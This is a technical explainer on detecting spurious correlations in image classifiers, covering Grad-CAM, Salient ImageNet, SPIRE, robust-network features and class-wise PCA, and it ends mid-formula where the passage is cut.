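# Detecting spurious correlations in image classifiers, including generator-produced images, without pixel-level labels

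## What counts as a spurious correlation in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "hummingbird", "bee" or "fountain". Its makers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. They don't specify what a hummingbird looks like, so anything in the pictures that helps predict the label can influence the answer, including things unrelated to the bird.

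A spurious correlation is an association between an image feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the label's meaning. For example, people like to photograph hummingbirds at feeders. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers, has about 1,300 training pictures for each of 1,000 categories. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures contain a feeder and another 15% contain part of one, although a feeder is not part of what "hummingbird" means. If a trained classifier uses a spurious correlation, that correlation is a shortcut.

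Shortcuts are easy to miss because classifiers are usually tested on unseen pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. Feeders appear with hummingbirds about as often in the test pictures, so a classifier that uses the feeder loses no accuracy and may even gain some. The errors appear on pictures where the association breaks. For example, several ImageNet classifiers labeled photographs of feeders with no bird as "hummingbird" when Neuhaus and colleagues tested them.

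### From pixels to a score

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Such a network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter gives a high number wherever the local pattern matches it. The grid of numbers from one filter is called an activation map. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones, so the last maps can respond to large patterns such as a wing or a flower. ResNet-50, a widely used design, has 2,048 of these final maps.

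The network then averages each map into a single number. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map, the average is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A^k_{ij}.$$

The list of all these averages is the feature vector. It records how much of each pattern the picture contains and discards where. Each category $c$ has its own weight $w^c_k$ for every entry, plus a constant $b_c$, and the category's score, or logit, is

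$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k + b_c.$$

The classifier predicts the category with the highest logit. Suppose one map responds to long thin beaks and another to the red plastic of feeders. If both have positive weights for "hummingbird", a feeder raises the hummingbird score whether or not a bird is there, because the sum doesn't distinguish the bird from its surroundings.

Because the score is a sum over positions as well as over maps, one can add up the weighted maps before averaging them and get a picture of where the score came from. An earlier technique, class activation mapping, did this for networks that end in the way just described. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to other convolutional networks by replacing the weights with gradients, that is, with the rate at which the score would change if the map's values changed:

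$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The first formula gives each map one importance value for the category. The second sums the maps, weighted by those values, and the function ReLU sets every negative result to zero, so that only regions that raised the score remain. For a network that ends in averaging and weighting, $\alpha^c_k$ equals $w^c_k$ up to a constant, so the older technique is a special case. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the heatmaps to locate objects in ImageNet pictures, leaving out ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%.

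The Grad-CAM heatmap is $L^c$ enlarged and laid over the photograph, and it can expose a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. The heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender as a shortcut. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which supported that suspicion.

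The heatmap alone is weaker evidence than it looks. It is coarse, a 14 × 14 grid for the older network VGG-16, and a warm patch on the lower half of a hummingbird photograph may correspond to the feeder, a flower or the bird's tail. It also relies on a linear approximation of everything the network computes after the chosen layer. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmap with the direct method of covering patches of the picture and recording how the score changed. Over 2,510 images the rank correlation was weak, at 0.254, though higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of the other heatmap methods they compared.

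### Two definitions

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define core attributes as the visual features that are always part of the object definition, and spurious attributes as those likely to occur with the object without being part of it. For example, a hummingbird's beak and wings are core attributes, while a feeder is a spurious one. Under this definition, the feeder is spurious even if no classifier uses it.

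Spurious attributes are harder to define than they seem. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi told crowd workers that an attribute is spurious if removing it would not change the label. The workers then marked "limbs" as spurious for the class "dog", since a dog with its legs out of view is still a dog. By the same test, a hummingbird's feet would be spurious, and perhaps its tail. Singla and Feizi therefore asked instead whether the attribute belongs to the object, which makes limbs a core attribute.

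Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition, in which the label and the spurious attributes are statistically independent once the core attributes are known. If someone already knows what the bird looks like, the presence of a feeder is no further evidence about the label. This works if the core attributes determine the label. In a photograph where leaves hide most of the bird, the visible core attributes do not, and a person would also take the feeder as a hint. Singla and Feizi call the formal definition incomplete because it leaves out other confounding factors.

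Neuhaus and colleagues define correlated features using sets of images, then define spurious and harmful features by how the classifier treats them. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, such as a hummingbird, and let $S$ be the set of all images that contain the feature, such as a feeder. The feeder is a *correlated* feature if some images lie in both sets and some lie in $S$ but outside $C_k$, meaning that feeders often appear with hummingbirds but do not imply them. It becomes a *spurious* feature once the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. It is *harmful* if the feeder alone, without a hummingbird, is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird". Taken literally, the set conditions for a correlated feature are very weak, since blue sky meets them for almost any outdoor object. Excluding such cases depends on the word "often", which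 has no threshold.

Spurious features cause two kinds of harm. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts "hummingbird" on all of $C_k \cup S$ rather than on $C_k$ alone, so it also gives that label to empty feeders. A *spurious shared feature* occurs with two classes but more often with one of them. For example, jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains. If the training set has more jets with fireboats, the classifier may label a fountain with a jet "fireboat". A feeder can cause both kinds of harm. Its parts imitate flowers, so it also attracts bees, and Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder that classifiers mislabel as "hummingbird".

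The bee pictures are clearer evidence than the photograph of an empty feeder. A classifier must choose a label from its list for every picture, so a strange answer to an empty feeder means less if the list has no label for feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues require high confidence for class extension, which helps somewhat. In the bee pictures, the bee was present and its label was on the list, but the feeder had more influence on the classifier's answer.

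If a classifier ignores a feeder, Singla and Feizi still count the feeder as a spurious attribute, but Neuhaus and colleagues consider it merely correlated. They use "spurious feature" to mean a shortcut.

### Correlation, encoding and reliance

Correlation, encoding and reliance are separate claims, and much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Feeders correlate with the label "hummingbird" if they appear more often in photographs with that label than in other photographs, which one can check by counting, without a network. A network encodes feeders if its feature vector, the numbers $F_k$, contains enough information to tell whether a feeder is present. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the feature vectors to predict whether the feature is present. A classifier relies on the feeder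 to the degree that changing the feeder changes the classifier's output.

The formula for the logit shows how a network can encode an object without relying on it to score a given category. If a map responds to feeders, the feature vector contains information about whether a feeder is present. But if the map's weight for "hummingbird" is zero, the map adds nothing to the hummingbird score. The network may have learned the map because it helps identify some other category.

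A classifier also may not rely on a correlation that exists in its training data. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, developed SPIRE, a method for measuring reliance in networks that detect everyday objects. To test whether a network used people to detect tennis rackets, they took photographs containing both, hid the people, and counted how often the network changed its answer about the racket. The answer changed 63% of the time. They ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding the second object changed the answer about the first at least 40% of the time. A person then has to decide which of these patterns are spurious, since some context is legitimate.

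Plumb and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 pictures in which they controlled the strength of the correlation. For 5 of 13 object pairs, even a nearly perfect correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy on pictures where the two objects occurred independently. A network can also rely on an object that is not correlated with the label. People appear in 54% of the photographs in the full training set and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, yet toothbrush and person were among the 29 pairs. Counting feeders in ImageNet therefore cannot establish whether a classifier uses them.

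A heatmap can't reliably show what a network relies on either. In one of their examples, a saliency map, which is a finer-grained relative of the Grad-CAM heatmap, suggests that the person in a photograph of a tennis player played no part in the detection of the racket. But the network no longer detected the racket when the person was hidden, and it still detected one when the racket was removed and the person left in.

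Tests of reliance also have a weakness, because the edit can disturb the network in unintended ways. SPIRE hides objects behind grey boxes, which are rare in ordinary photographs. Singla and Feizi avoided blacking out regions for this reason and added mild random noise instead. With a standard ResNet-50 and the class "drake", noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. For the tennis racket, unedited photographs support the grey-box result. The network found 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without. The two groups of pictures may differ in other ways, such as the size of the racket, but this comparison doesn't depend on the boxes, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

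### Outlines of objects and their price

To hide the people in a photograph, Plumb and colleagues had to know which pixels the people occupied. An annotation that records this is called a pixel-level label, or segmentation mask. They took their masks from COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes in which crowd workers outlined 2.5 million objects of 91 types. They also used the masks to repair the network. They cut objects out of training pictures or pasted them in until the main object and its companion appeared independently of each other, then retrained the network.

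Pixel-level labels take a long time to make. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, report more than 22 hours of work per 1,000 outlines, or over 55,000 hours for the collection, on top of about 30,000 hours spent listing the objects in each picture and marking where they were. Only about one worker in three passed the training task, and three to five other workers checked every outline. For Pascal VOC, an older collection with 20 categories, *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020) puts the time at 20 seconds per picture for naming the categories present and 239.7 seconds for full outlines.

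Outlining objects has since become less work. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a model that outlines every instance of a named concept. Its proposals and automatic checks doubled the throughput of human annotators on pictures of food and drink, a domain new to the model. Ready-made outlines can also help against shortcuts. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used masks from an existing segmentation model to separate objects from misleading backgrounds before classification, and came close to perfect accuracy on Waterbirds, a test set that pairs land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. Exact outlines may not be necessary. For most of the ImageNet pictures that *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) examined, replacing outlines with rectangles changed the scores for spurious reliance by less than 0.05, though the difference was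 larger for diagonal or thin objects.

Using automatic outlines to audit a classifier is risky because segmentation models can take shortcuts too. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), models trained on a version of Waterbirds could outline a bird plausibly but label it as the wrong kind because of the background.

Even if pixel-level labels were cheap, they would still identify only the features someone had thought to label. An outline of the hummingbird separates the bird from everything else, but someone has to think of feeders before they can label the feeder. Singla and Feizi raise this objection to methods that begin with a human list of suspected features, because these methods miss anything the network uses that is not on the list. Methods that start from patterns inside the network let people examine the patterns first and name the suspected features afterwards, provided that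 they can recognise the patterns.

### Why researchers turn to adversarially robust networks

Images that have similar features in an ordinary network often don't look alike to people. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of the first until its feature vector nearly matched that of the second. To a person, the adjusted photograph still looked like the first. An ordinary network's features can evidently depend on faint pixel patterns that people do not notice. The same weakness makes adversarial examples possible, which are pictures with tiny alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

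Adversarial training was developed as a defence. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average error, or loss $\mathcal{L}$, over pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

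At each step, adversarial training searches for the pixel change of size at most $\varepsilon$ that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Patterns that small pixel changes can erase or create are therefore of little use to the network. Engstrom and colleagues argue that because people also ignore such small changes, this training pushes the network towards features closer to the ones people use.

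Their experiments fit the argument. When they repeated the matching exercise with a robust network, the adjusted photograph came to resemble the second one. They also tried feature visualisation, which starts from any image, even random noise, and alters it to maximise a single feature's activation. Ordinary networks mostly produced meaningless texture, while robust networks produced recognisable patterns, with the same pattern for a given feature from different starting images. Feature visualisation can help identify what a neuron responds to when its heatmap covers more than one object. In an example from Singla and Feizi, the heatmap for one neuron covered both a cougar and some wires, and amplifying the neuron showed that it responded to the wires.

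Robust networks are easier to interpret, but they are somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, and people seldom deploy them. A feeder neuron in a robust network is direct evidence of what that network encodes, but showing that an ordinary classifier relies on feeders requires testing that classifier. "Robust feature" often means a neuron of an adversarially trained network, but *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) uses the phrase for features that a second, simpler model associates with correct classification, without adversarial training.

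### Two roles for generated images

Generated images matter here in two ways, and "spurious" means something different in each. One is as training or test data for an ordinary object classifier. Dammu and Shah expect generated images to make up a growing share of training data, partly because developers already use them to enlarge their datasets. If a generator tends to put a feeder beside every hummingbird, every classifier trained on its images is exposed to the same spurious correlation. Generators also produce malformed objects. Dammu and Shah doubt that strict definitions or segmentation will hold up on such images, and they broaden the notion of a core attribute to include deformities such as a third leg.

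In the other role, "generated" is itself the label. A generated-image detector has to tell whether a picture is a photograph or came from a generative model, so the hummingbird and the feeder are both irrelevant. Singla and Feizi's definition does not apply here, because the label names an origin and not an object whose parts one could list. The set-based definition still applies. Suppose all the photographs in a detector's training set were JPEG-compressed and the generated pictures were not. The absence of compression traces would then predict "generated" very well without being part of what the word means, and it would extend over the whole picture, so no outline could isolate it. An uncompressed photograph would lack those traces without being generated, just as a picture can show a feeder without a hummingbird.

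## People labelling the features of adversarially robust networks

Salient ImageNet is a collection of ImageNet pictures with core and spurious regions marked. Singla and Feizi built it in 2021 by taking patterns that an adversarially robust network had learned and asking crowd workers whether each one belonged to the object. The answers let them mark these regions in tens of thousands of pictures that nobody had outlined.

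### Choosing five neurons for each class

They started with a robust ResNet-50, trained to withstand pixel changes of size up to $\varepsilon = 3$. With 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes, there are over two million pairs of a class and a neuron. To choose which pairs to show people, they ranked the neurons by how much each one contributes to the class score. Let $P_c$ be the set of training pictures that the robust network assigns to class $c$. The neural feature importance of neuron $k$ for that class is its mean activation over those pictures times its weight:

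$$I^c_k = w^c_k \cdot \frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{x \in P_c} F_k(x).$$

Because the logit is a weighted sum, the importances of all 2,048 neurons plus the constant $b_c$ add up exactly to the average logit over $P_c$. Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the highest importance for each class.

Here is an example with invented numbers for "hummingbird":

| Pattern that activates the neuron | Mean activation | Weight | Importance |
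|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Green leaves | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Feeder | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The leaf neuron is the most active of the three but has little weight, so it ranks below the beak neuron. Suppose the feeder neuron's mean of 0.3 comes from an activation of 2.0 in the 15% of pictures that show a feeder and zero in the rest. In a picture with a feeder, it adds 2.0 to the hummingbird score, more than the beak neuron adds on average, yet it ranks last. The ranking favours patterns that occur in most pictures of a class, so a strong shortcut that occurs in few of them can fall outside the top five. Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at every rank, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so they suggest that a thorough audit should cover more than the top five.

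An earlier method, Barlow, chose neurons by how much their activations revealed about the classifier's errors. It therefore misses shortcuts that produce correct answers, such as using a feeder to identify the hummingbird on it.

### The workers' verdict

For each pair, the workers saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most strongly, out of those the robust network had assigned to the class. Each picture came with a heatmap, which is the neuron's own activation map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the picture. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, it involves no class score. The workers also saw the result of a feature attack, which is feature visualisation that starts from the picture $x$ itself:

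$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} F_k(x + \delta).$$

The attack takes 25 steps of gradient ascent and keeps the total change $\delta$ within a limit $\rho$.

A second panel described the class with its names, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three example pictures. The workers said whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each pair. Singla and Feizi labelled the neuron spurious for that class if most workers chose "separate object" or "background", and core otherwise.

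The workers' reasons suggest that their verdicts depend mainly on the heatmaps. They used "highlighted", the study's term for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its term for the feature attacks, only 29 times. The instructions encouraged this by telling workers to ignore the feature attack unless the heatmap covered several objects. But heatmaps often cover several objects, such as a bird and the branch under it, and a worker who then skips the feature attack has little basis for choosing between them.

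The study covered 232 classes with five features each, or 1,160 class-feature pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Some neurons were spurious for two classes, which can explain why a classifier confuses them. For example, a neuron that responds to tree branches was spurious for both the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a bird.

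### From five pictures to a million masks

Singla and Feizi then extended the workers' verdicts to pictures that no worker had judged. For each pair of class and neuron, they took the 65 training pictures of the class that most activated the neuron, about 5% of the class, and used the activation maps as soft masks, which give each pixel a value between 0 and 1. To check that the neuron responded to the same thing across the 65 pictures, they showed workers the five with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, or 95%, most workers saw the same attribute in both groups. This check tested only whether the attribute stayed the same, so the judgement that it was spurious still rested on the original five pictures. The resulting dataset has 52,521 pictures.

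Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied the procedure to the other 768 classes and called the result Salient ImageNet-1M. Over all 1,000 classes, workers judged 630 of 5,000 features spurious, and 357 classes had at least one. Singla and Feizi had picked the original 232 classes because networks classified them most or least accurately. This non-random selection seems to have mattered little, because workers judged 13.8% of features spurious in those classes and 12.2% in the other 768.

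The labour was small compared with outlining the objects in COCO. The new classes required 19,200 judgments at 10 cents each, or about 240 hours of work at the average pay of 8 dollars an hour. But the masks are much rougher than outlines, and they get worse on pictures that activate the feature less strongly than the ones people judged. Singla and colleagues checked the 260 most activating pictures for each class-feature pair, about a fifth of the class. The heatmaps stayed on the same attribute for 96.48% of core features but only 86.83% of spurious ones. This is probably because every picture of a hummingbird shows some of the bird, while far fewer show a feeder. Beyond the pictures with feeders, the neuron's strongest responses are to something else.

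### Adding noise to test reliance

To test ordinary classifiers as well as the robust network, Singla and Feizi used the masks to add random noise to one region at a time:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise, $m$ is the soft mask, $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the noise strength. If a classifier does not use a region, mild noise there should not change its predictions. This is the test in which a standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy on drakes from noise on the water than from noise on the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region did. This criterion is lenient, since one such pair of regions is enough for a class to count.

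The comparison is also flawed because, with the same $\sigma$, a larger mask adds more noise in total, and the spurious masks were usually larger. In an appendix, Singla and Feizi increase the noise on the core regions until the totals are about equal. They report similar trends, but their figures for 15 classes are more mixed. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for seven of those classes. Each test used 65 pictures, so one picture changes the accuracy by about 1.5 points.

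| Class | Noise on core region, σ = 0.25 | Noise on core region, total matched | Noise on spurious region, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 1.5 | 3.1 | 46.2 |
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 3.1 | 16.9 | 43.1 |
| Brambling | 1.5 | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Bulbul | 4.6 | 29.2 | 27.7 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |

After the total noise was matched, the spurious region still mattered more for 11 of the 15 classes, including the drake, where core noise caused a loss of at most 16.9 points. The order reversed for the house finch, jacamar and coucal, and by a single image for the bulbul, so the results for these four classes depend on which comparison is used. Neither comparison is obviously fairer, because matching the totals puts stronger noise on each pixel of the smaller region.

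Singla and Feizi also added noise to all core regions and to all spurious regions in tests of four standard models, two from the ResNet family and two EfficientNets. At every noise level, accuracy fell by similar amounts for both kinds of region, and they concluded that the models did not distinguish between the two.

A better-controlled test a year later contradicts that conclusion. Singla and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison used different pictures for core and spurious noise, that the spurious masks were less reliable, and that the two kinds of mask could overlap. In their test, they added noise to each picture either on its core mask or on everything outside it. All 42 models lost more accuracy from noise on the core. A standard ResNet-50 lost 34.6 points from noise on the core and 7.8 from noise elsewhere. However, the new test may overstate how much the models rely on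 the core, because some of what it counts as core is background close to the object. The original masks often missed parts of the object, so Singla and colleagues enlarged them by 30 pixels in every direction, in pictures 224 pixels wide.

To compare models that tolerate noise to different degrees, they defined relative core sensitivity. Let $a_C$ be the accuracy with noise outside the core, $a_S$ the accuracy with noise on the core, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. Then

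$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so a score of 1 means the model is as sensitive to the core, relative to the rest, as its average allows. For the ResNet-50, the accuracies were 84.5% and 57.6%, which gives 0.46. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and vision transformers, which process an image as patches, averaged 0.23. Singla and colleagues infer that transformers rely more on spurious features. The raw losses make this less clear, because DeiT-B, a transformer, lost only 1.1 points from noise outside the core, far less than the ResNet-50. Its score is low, at 0.22, because noise on the core lowered its accuracy by only 4.1 points.

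Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The robust networks that supply the labels may therefore rely on spurious features somewhat more than the ordinary networks people want to audit.

Singla and colleagues also used the masks for training. They added noise outside the core regions and penalised the network for sensitivity there. Accuracy under noise outside the core rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Training and testing used the same kind of noise, so part of the gain may be tolerance of noise.

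### What a verdict establishes

A majority verdict of "spurious" means that most labellers do not see the highlighted pattern as part of the object. The importance score measures how much the pattern's neuron contributes to the robust network's score for that class. Neither measures how much a standard classifier relies on the pattern. For "bullet train", the most important neuron was spurious, but adding noise to its region made the standard ResNet-50 classify only one fewer of 65 pictures correctly. For "sandbar", a spurious neuron ranked fifth in importance, and adding noise to its region lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 60 percentage points.

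Each label of "spurious" or "core" also applies only to a particular class, so a list of spurious neurons needs to include their classes. For example, one neuron that probably responds to mountains was labelled spurious for the alpine ibex, the marmot and skis, but core for valleys and volcanoes.

Spurious features can help a network classify images correctly. In one photograph, most of the match was out of the frame, but the robust network still recognised a matchstick from the flame, a spurious feature of that class. To see how often such features help, Singla and colleagues compared pictures the robust network correctly assigned to a class with pictures it wrongly assigned to that class. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned pictures had stronger spurious features and weaker core features than the correct ones, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes the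 pattern was the opposite, and the spurious features seemed to help. The comparison uses no noise, so it avoids the problems of the noise test, but it shows only that the activations and the errors are correlated.

A class with no features labelled spurious may still have shortcuts, because they may lie outside the top five neurons or the robust network may not encode them. Singla and Feizi also concede that their approach may fail for signals that have no location in the image, such as gender or race. For example, a worker asked whether a face is part of a nurse would presumably say yes. A neuron that responds to faces would then count as core, even if the network that told doctors from nurses was using faces as a cue to gender.

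### Later work with the labels

Researchers still use these labels, mostly as a reference for judging newer methods. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) generate images that strongly activate a chosen class and have a language model describe what the images have in common. They asked 100 crowd workers to compare the generated images with Salient ImageNet's heatmaps. *LINE* (2026) describes an automatic method for naming what neurons respond to and compares its names with DEXTER's on three classes that rely mainly on core features and three with strongly spurious ones. DEXTER named one neuron "park" and LINE named it "car mirror", so automatic names cannot yet simply replace people's judgements. Both studies assume the 2021 labels are correct, so they could not have discovered errors in them.

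*UNBOX* (2026) provides a more independent check. Its method searches for descriptions of images that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, using only the classifier's output probabilities and not its training data or neurons. The classifier assigned scenes of typing to "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. This fits, and goes beyond, the workers' verdict that all five features of that class were spurious.

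Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, tested what spurious regions do to the class score. They took candidate regions from the Salient ImageNet labels and located them afresh with two newer models, Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, and SAM, which outlines them. They divided each picture into 49 patches, hid many of them, and measured how the score changed when they added the suspect region $D$ to the patches $T$ that remained visible:

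$$\Delta_D(T) = v(T \cup D) - v(T),$$

where $v$ is the logit of the correct class. They were looking for regions that raise the score when the other visible patches are weak evidence for the class and lower it when those patches are strong evidence. They found 354 for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer. These counts do not tell us how common the reversal is, since Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions that showed it, and pictures with hidden patches are unlike anything in ordinary training data.

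In one photograph of a stove, the visible surroundings alone gave a stove score of 9.00, and adding the fire lowered it to 7.80. With less of the stove visible, adding the fire raised the score. The workers' verdict does not distinguish these effects. Adding noise to the fire in an otherwise complete picture measures the fire's influence when the rest of the stove is visible, but not when less of it is.

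## Photographs that show the suspect feature without the object

If a classifier confidently answers "hummingbird" for a photograph of a feeder with no bird, something other than a bird was enough to produce that answer. This is direct evidence about whether a spurious feature is harmful. When the photograph also contains a hummingbird, a heatmap may cover the feeder, but the network might have recognised the bird anyway. Tests that add noise to the feeder have the same limit.

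Testing a classifier on photographs that show the suspect feature without the object requires no outline of the object and no editing. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that noise and masks depend on accurate outlines, that a masked object still shows its silhouette, and that a box large enough to hide the silhouette can cover much of the scene. It is hard to know which photographs to look for. To find out, Neuhaus and colleagues examine neurons in an adversarially robust ResNet-50, as Singla and Feizi do, but they look at combinations of neurons rather than single ones.

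### Splitting a class score into components

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. In class-wise neural PCA, Neuhaus and colleagues apply it to the training pictures of one class at a time. They first multiply each entry of the feature vector by its weight for the class $c$:

$$\psi^c_k(x) = w^c_k F_k(x).$$

These products are the neurons' contributions to the logit. A neuron with a weight near zero for "hummingbird" now has almost no effect on the analysis, however much its activation varies.

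Next they compute the average $\bar\psi^c$ over the set $T_c$ of training pictures labelled $c$, and the covariance matrix

$$C = \sum_{x \in T_c} \big(\psi^c(x)-\bar\psi^c\big)\big(\psi^c(x)-\bar\psi^c\big)^{\top}.$$

The matrix records how far each neuron's contribution strays from its average and which contributions rise and fall together. Its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Component $l$ contributes

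$$\alpha^c_l(x) = \langle \mathbf 1, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi^c(x)-\bar\psi^c,\; v_l\rangle$$

to the score, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The second factor measures how far the picture lies along the direction, and the first converts that distance into points of class score. Adding up all the components gives back the original logit:

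$$y^c(x) = \sum_l \alpha^c_l(x) + \langle \mathbf 1, \bar\psi^c\rangle + b_c.$$

The last two terms are the same for every picture.

In an invented example with two neurons, the beak neuron adds 1.0 to the hummingbird score in half of the training pictures and 1.4 in the other half. The feeder neuron, as in the earlier example, adds 2.0 in 15% of the pictures and nothing in the rest. The averages are 1.2 and 0.3, and $b_c$ is zero. If the two neurons vary independently, each eigenvector points along a single neuron. The variance is 0.04 for the beak and 0.51 for the feeder, so the feeder is the first component, although its average contribution, the measure that Singla and Feizi used, is smaller than the beak's.

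| Picture | Beak component | Feeder component | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear hummingbird, no feeder | +0.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Clear hummingbird on a feeder | +0.2 | +1.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Feeder, no bird | −1.2 | +1.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The empty feeder gets a higher score than the hummingbird without a feeder. In a real network, several neurons might respond to parts of the feeder, such as the red plastic and the dish. Their contributions would rise and fall together, so one component could combine them.

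The components are orthogonal, so the leading ones tend to show different things, unlike the leading neurons. Neuhaus and colleagues compared components and neurons on Singla and Feizi's robust network. The top five neurons for "hummingbird" responded to similar pictures and missed the feeder. For "badger", three of the top five neurons had the same five most activating pictures. Four neurons for "groom" responded to much the same pictures, yet the crowd workers had labelled three of these neurons spurious and one core.

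PCA can also miss a spurious feature, because it finds only what varies within a class. If every hummingbird picture showed the same feeder, the feeder's contribution would be part of the constant, and no component would reveal it.

### From components to a list of suspects

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniformly grey image $g$ and change it, within a fixed budget, to make the component's contribution as large as possible:

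$$z^c_l = g + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}\; \alpha^c_l(g+\delta).$$

Singla and Feizi's feature attack starts from a photograph that already shows the pattern, so it may only strengthen that pattern. A grey starting image has no pattern to strengthen. If a feeder emerges from it without a bird, and the network assigns the result a high hummingbird probability, the feeder is probably enough to trigger that prediction.

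Checking all 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes would be impractical. The variance falls off quickly, so they visualised only the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha^c_l$, and Grad-CAM heatmaps computed for the component instead of the class. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image showed mainly something other than the class object, the five pictures consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object.

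This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked components, so the check could not recover any that the researcher had missed.

Comparison with Salient ImageNet suggests that both audits missed many spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 of their classes for a test set and list 46 of these, including hummingbird, koala and freight car, as having no spurious feature in Salient ImageNet. That count may be slightly high, because it includes the bullet train, for which Singla and Feizi did report one. Salient ImageNet also has spurious features in 357 classes, at least 124 of which have none in the newer list. This is partly because Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for features that could trigger the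 class by themselves.

### The Spurious ImageNet test

One can use a component for feeders to search for photographs of them. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha^c_l$. They kept a photograph if at least two of four classifiers (the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary networks) assigned it to the class and two people agreed that it showed the spurious feature but not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes.

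For each class, they measure reliance by comparing these photographs with ImageNet test pictures that do contain the object. If $p_c$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the class, the measure is the area under the curve, or AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_c = P\big(p_c(x_{\text{object}}) > p_c(x_{\text{feature only}})\big),$$

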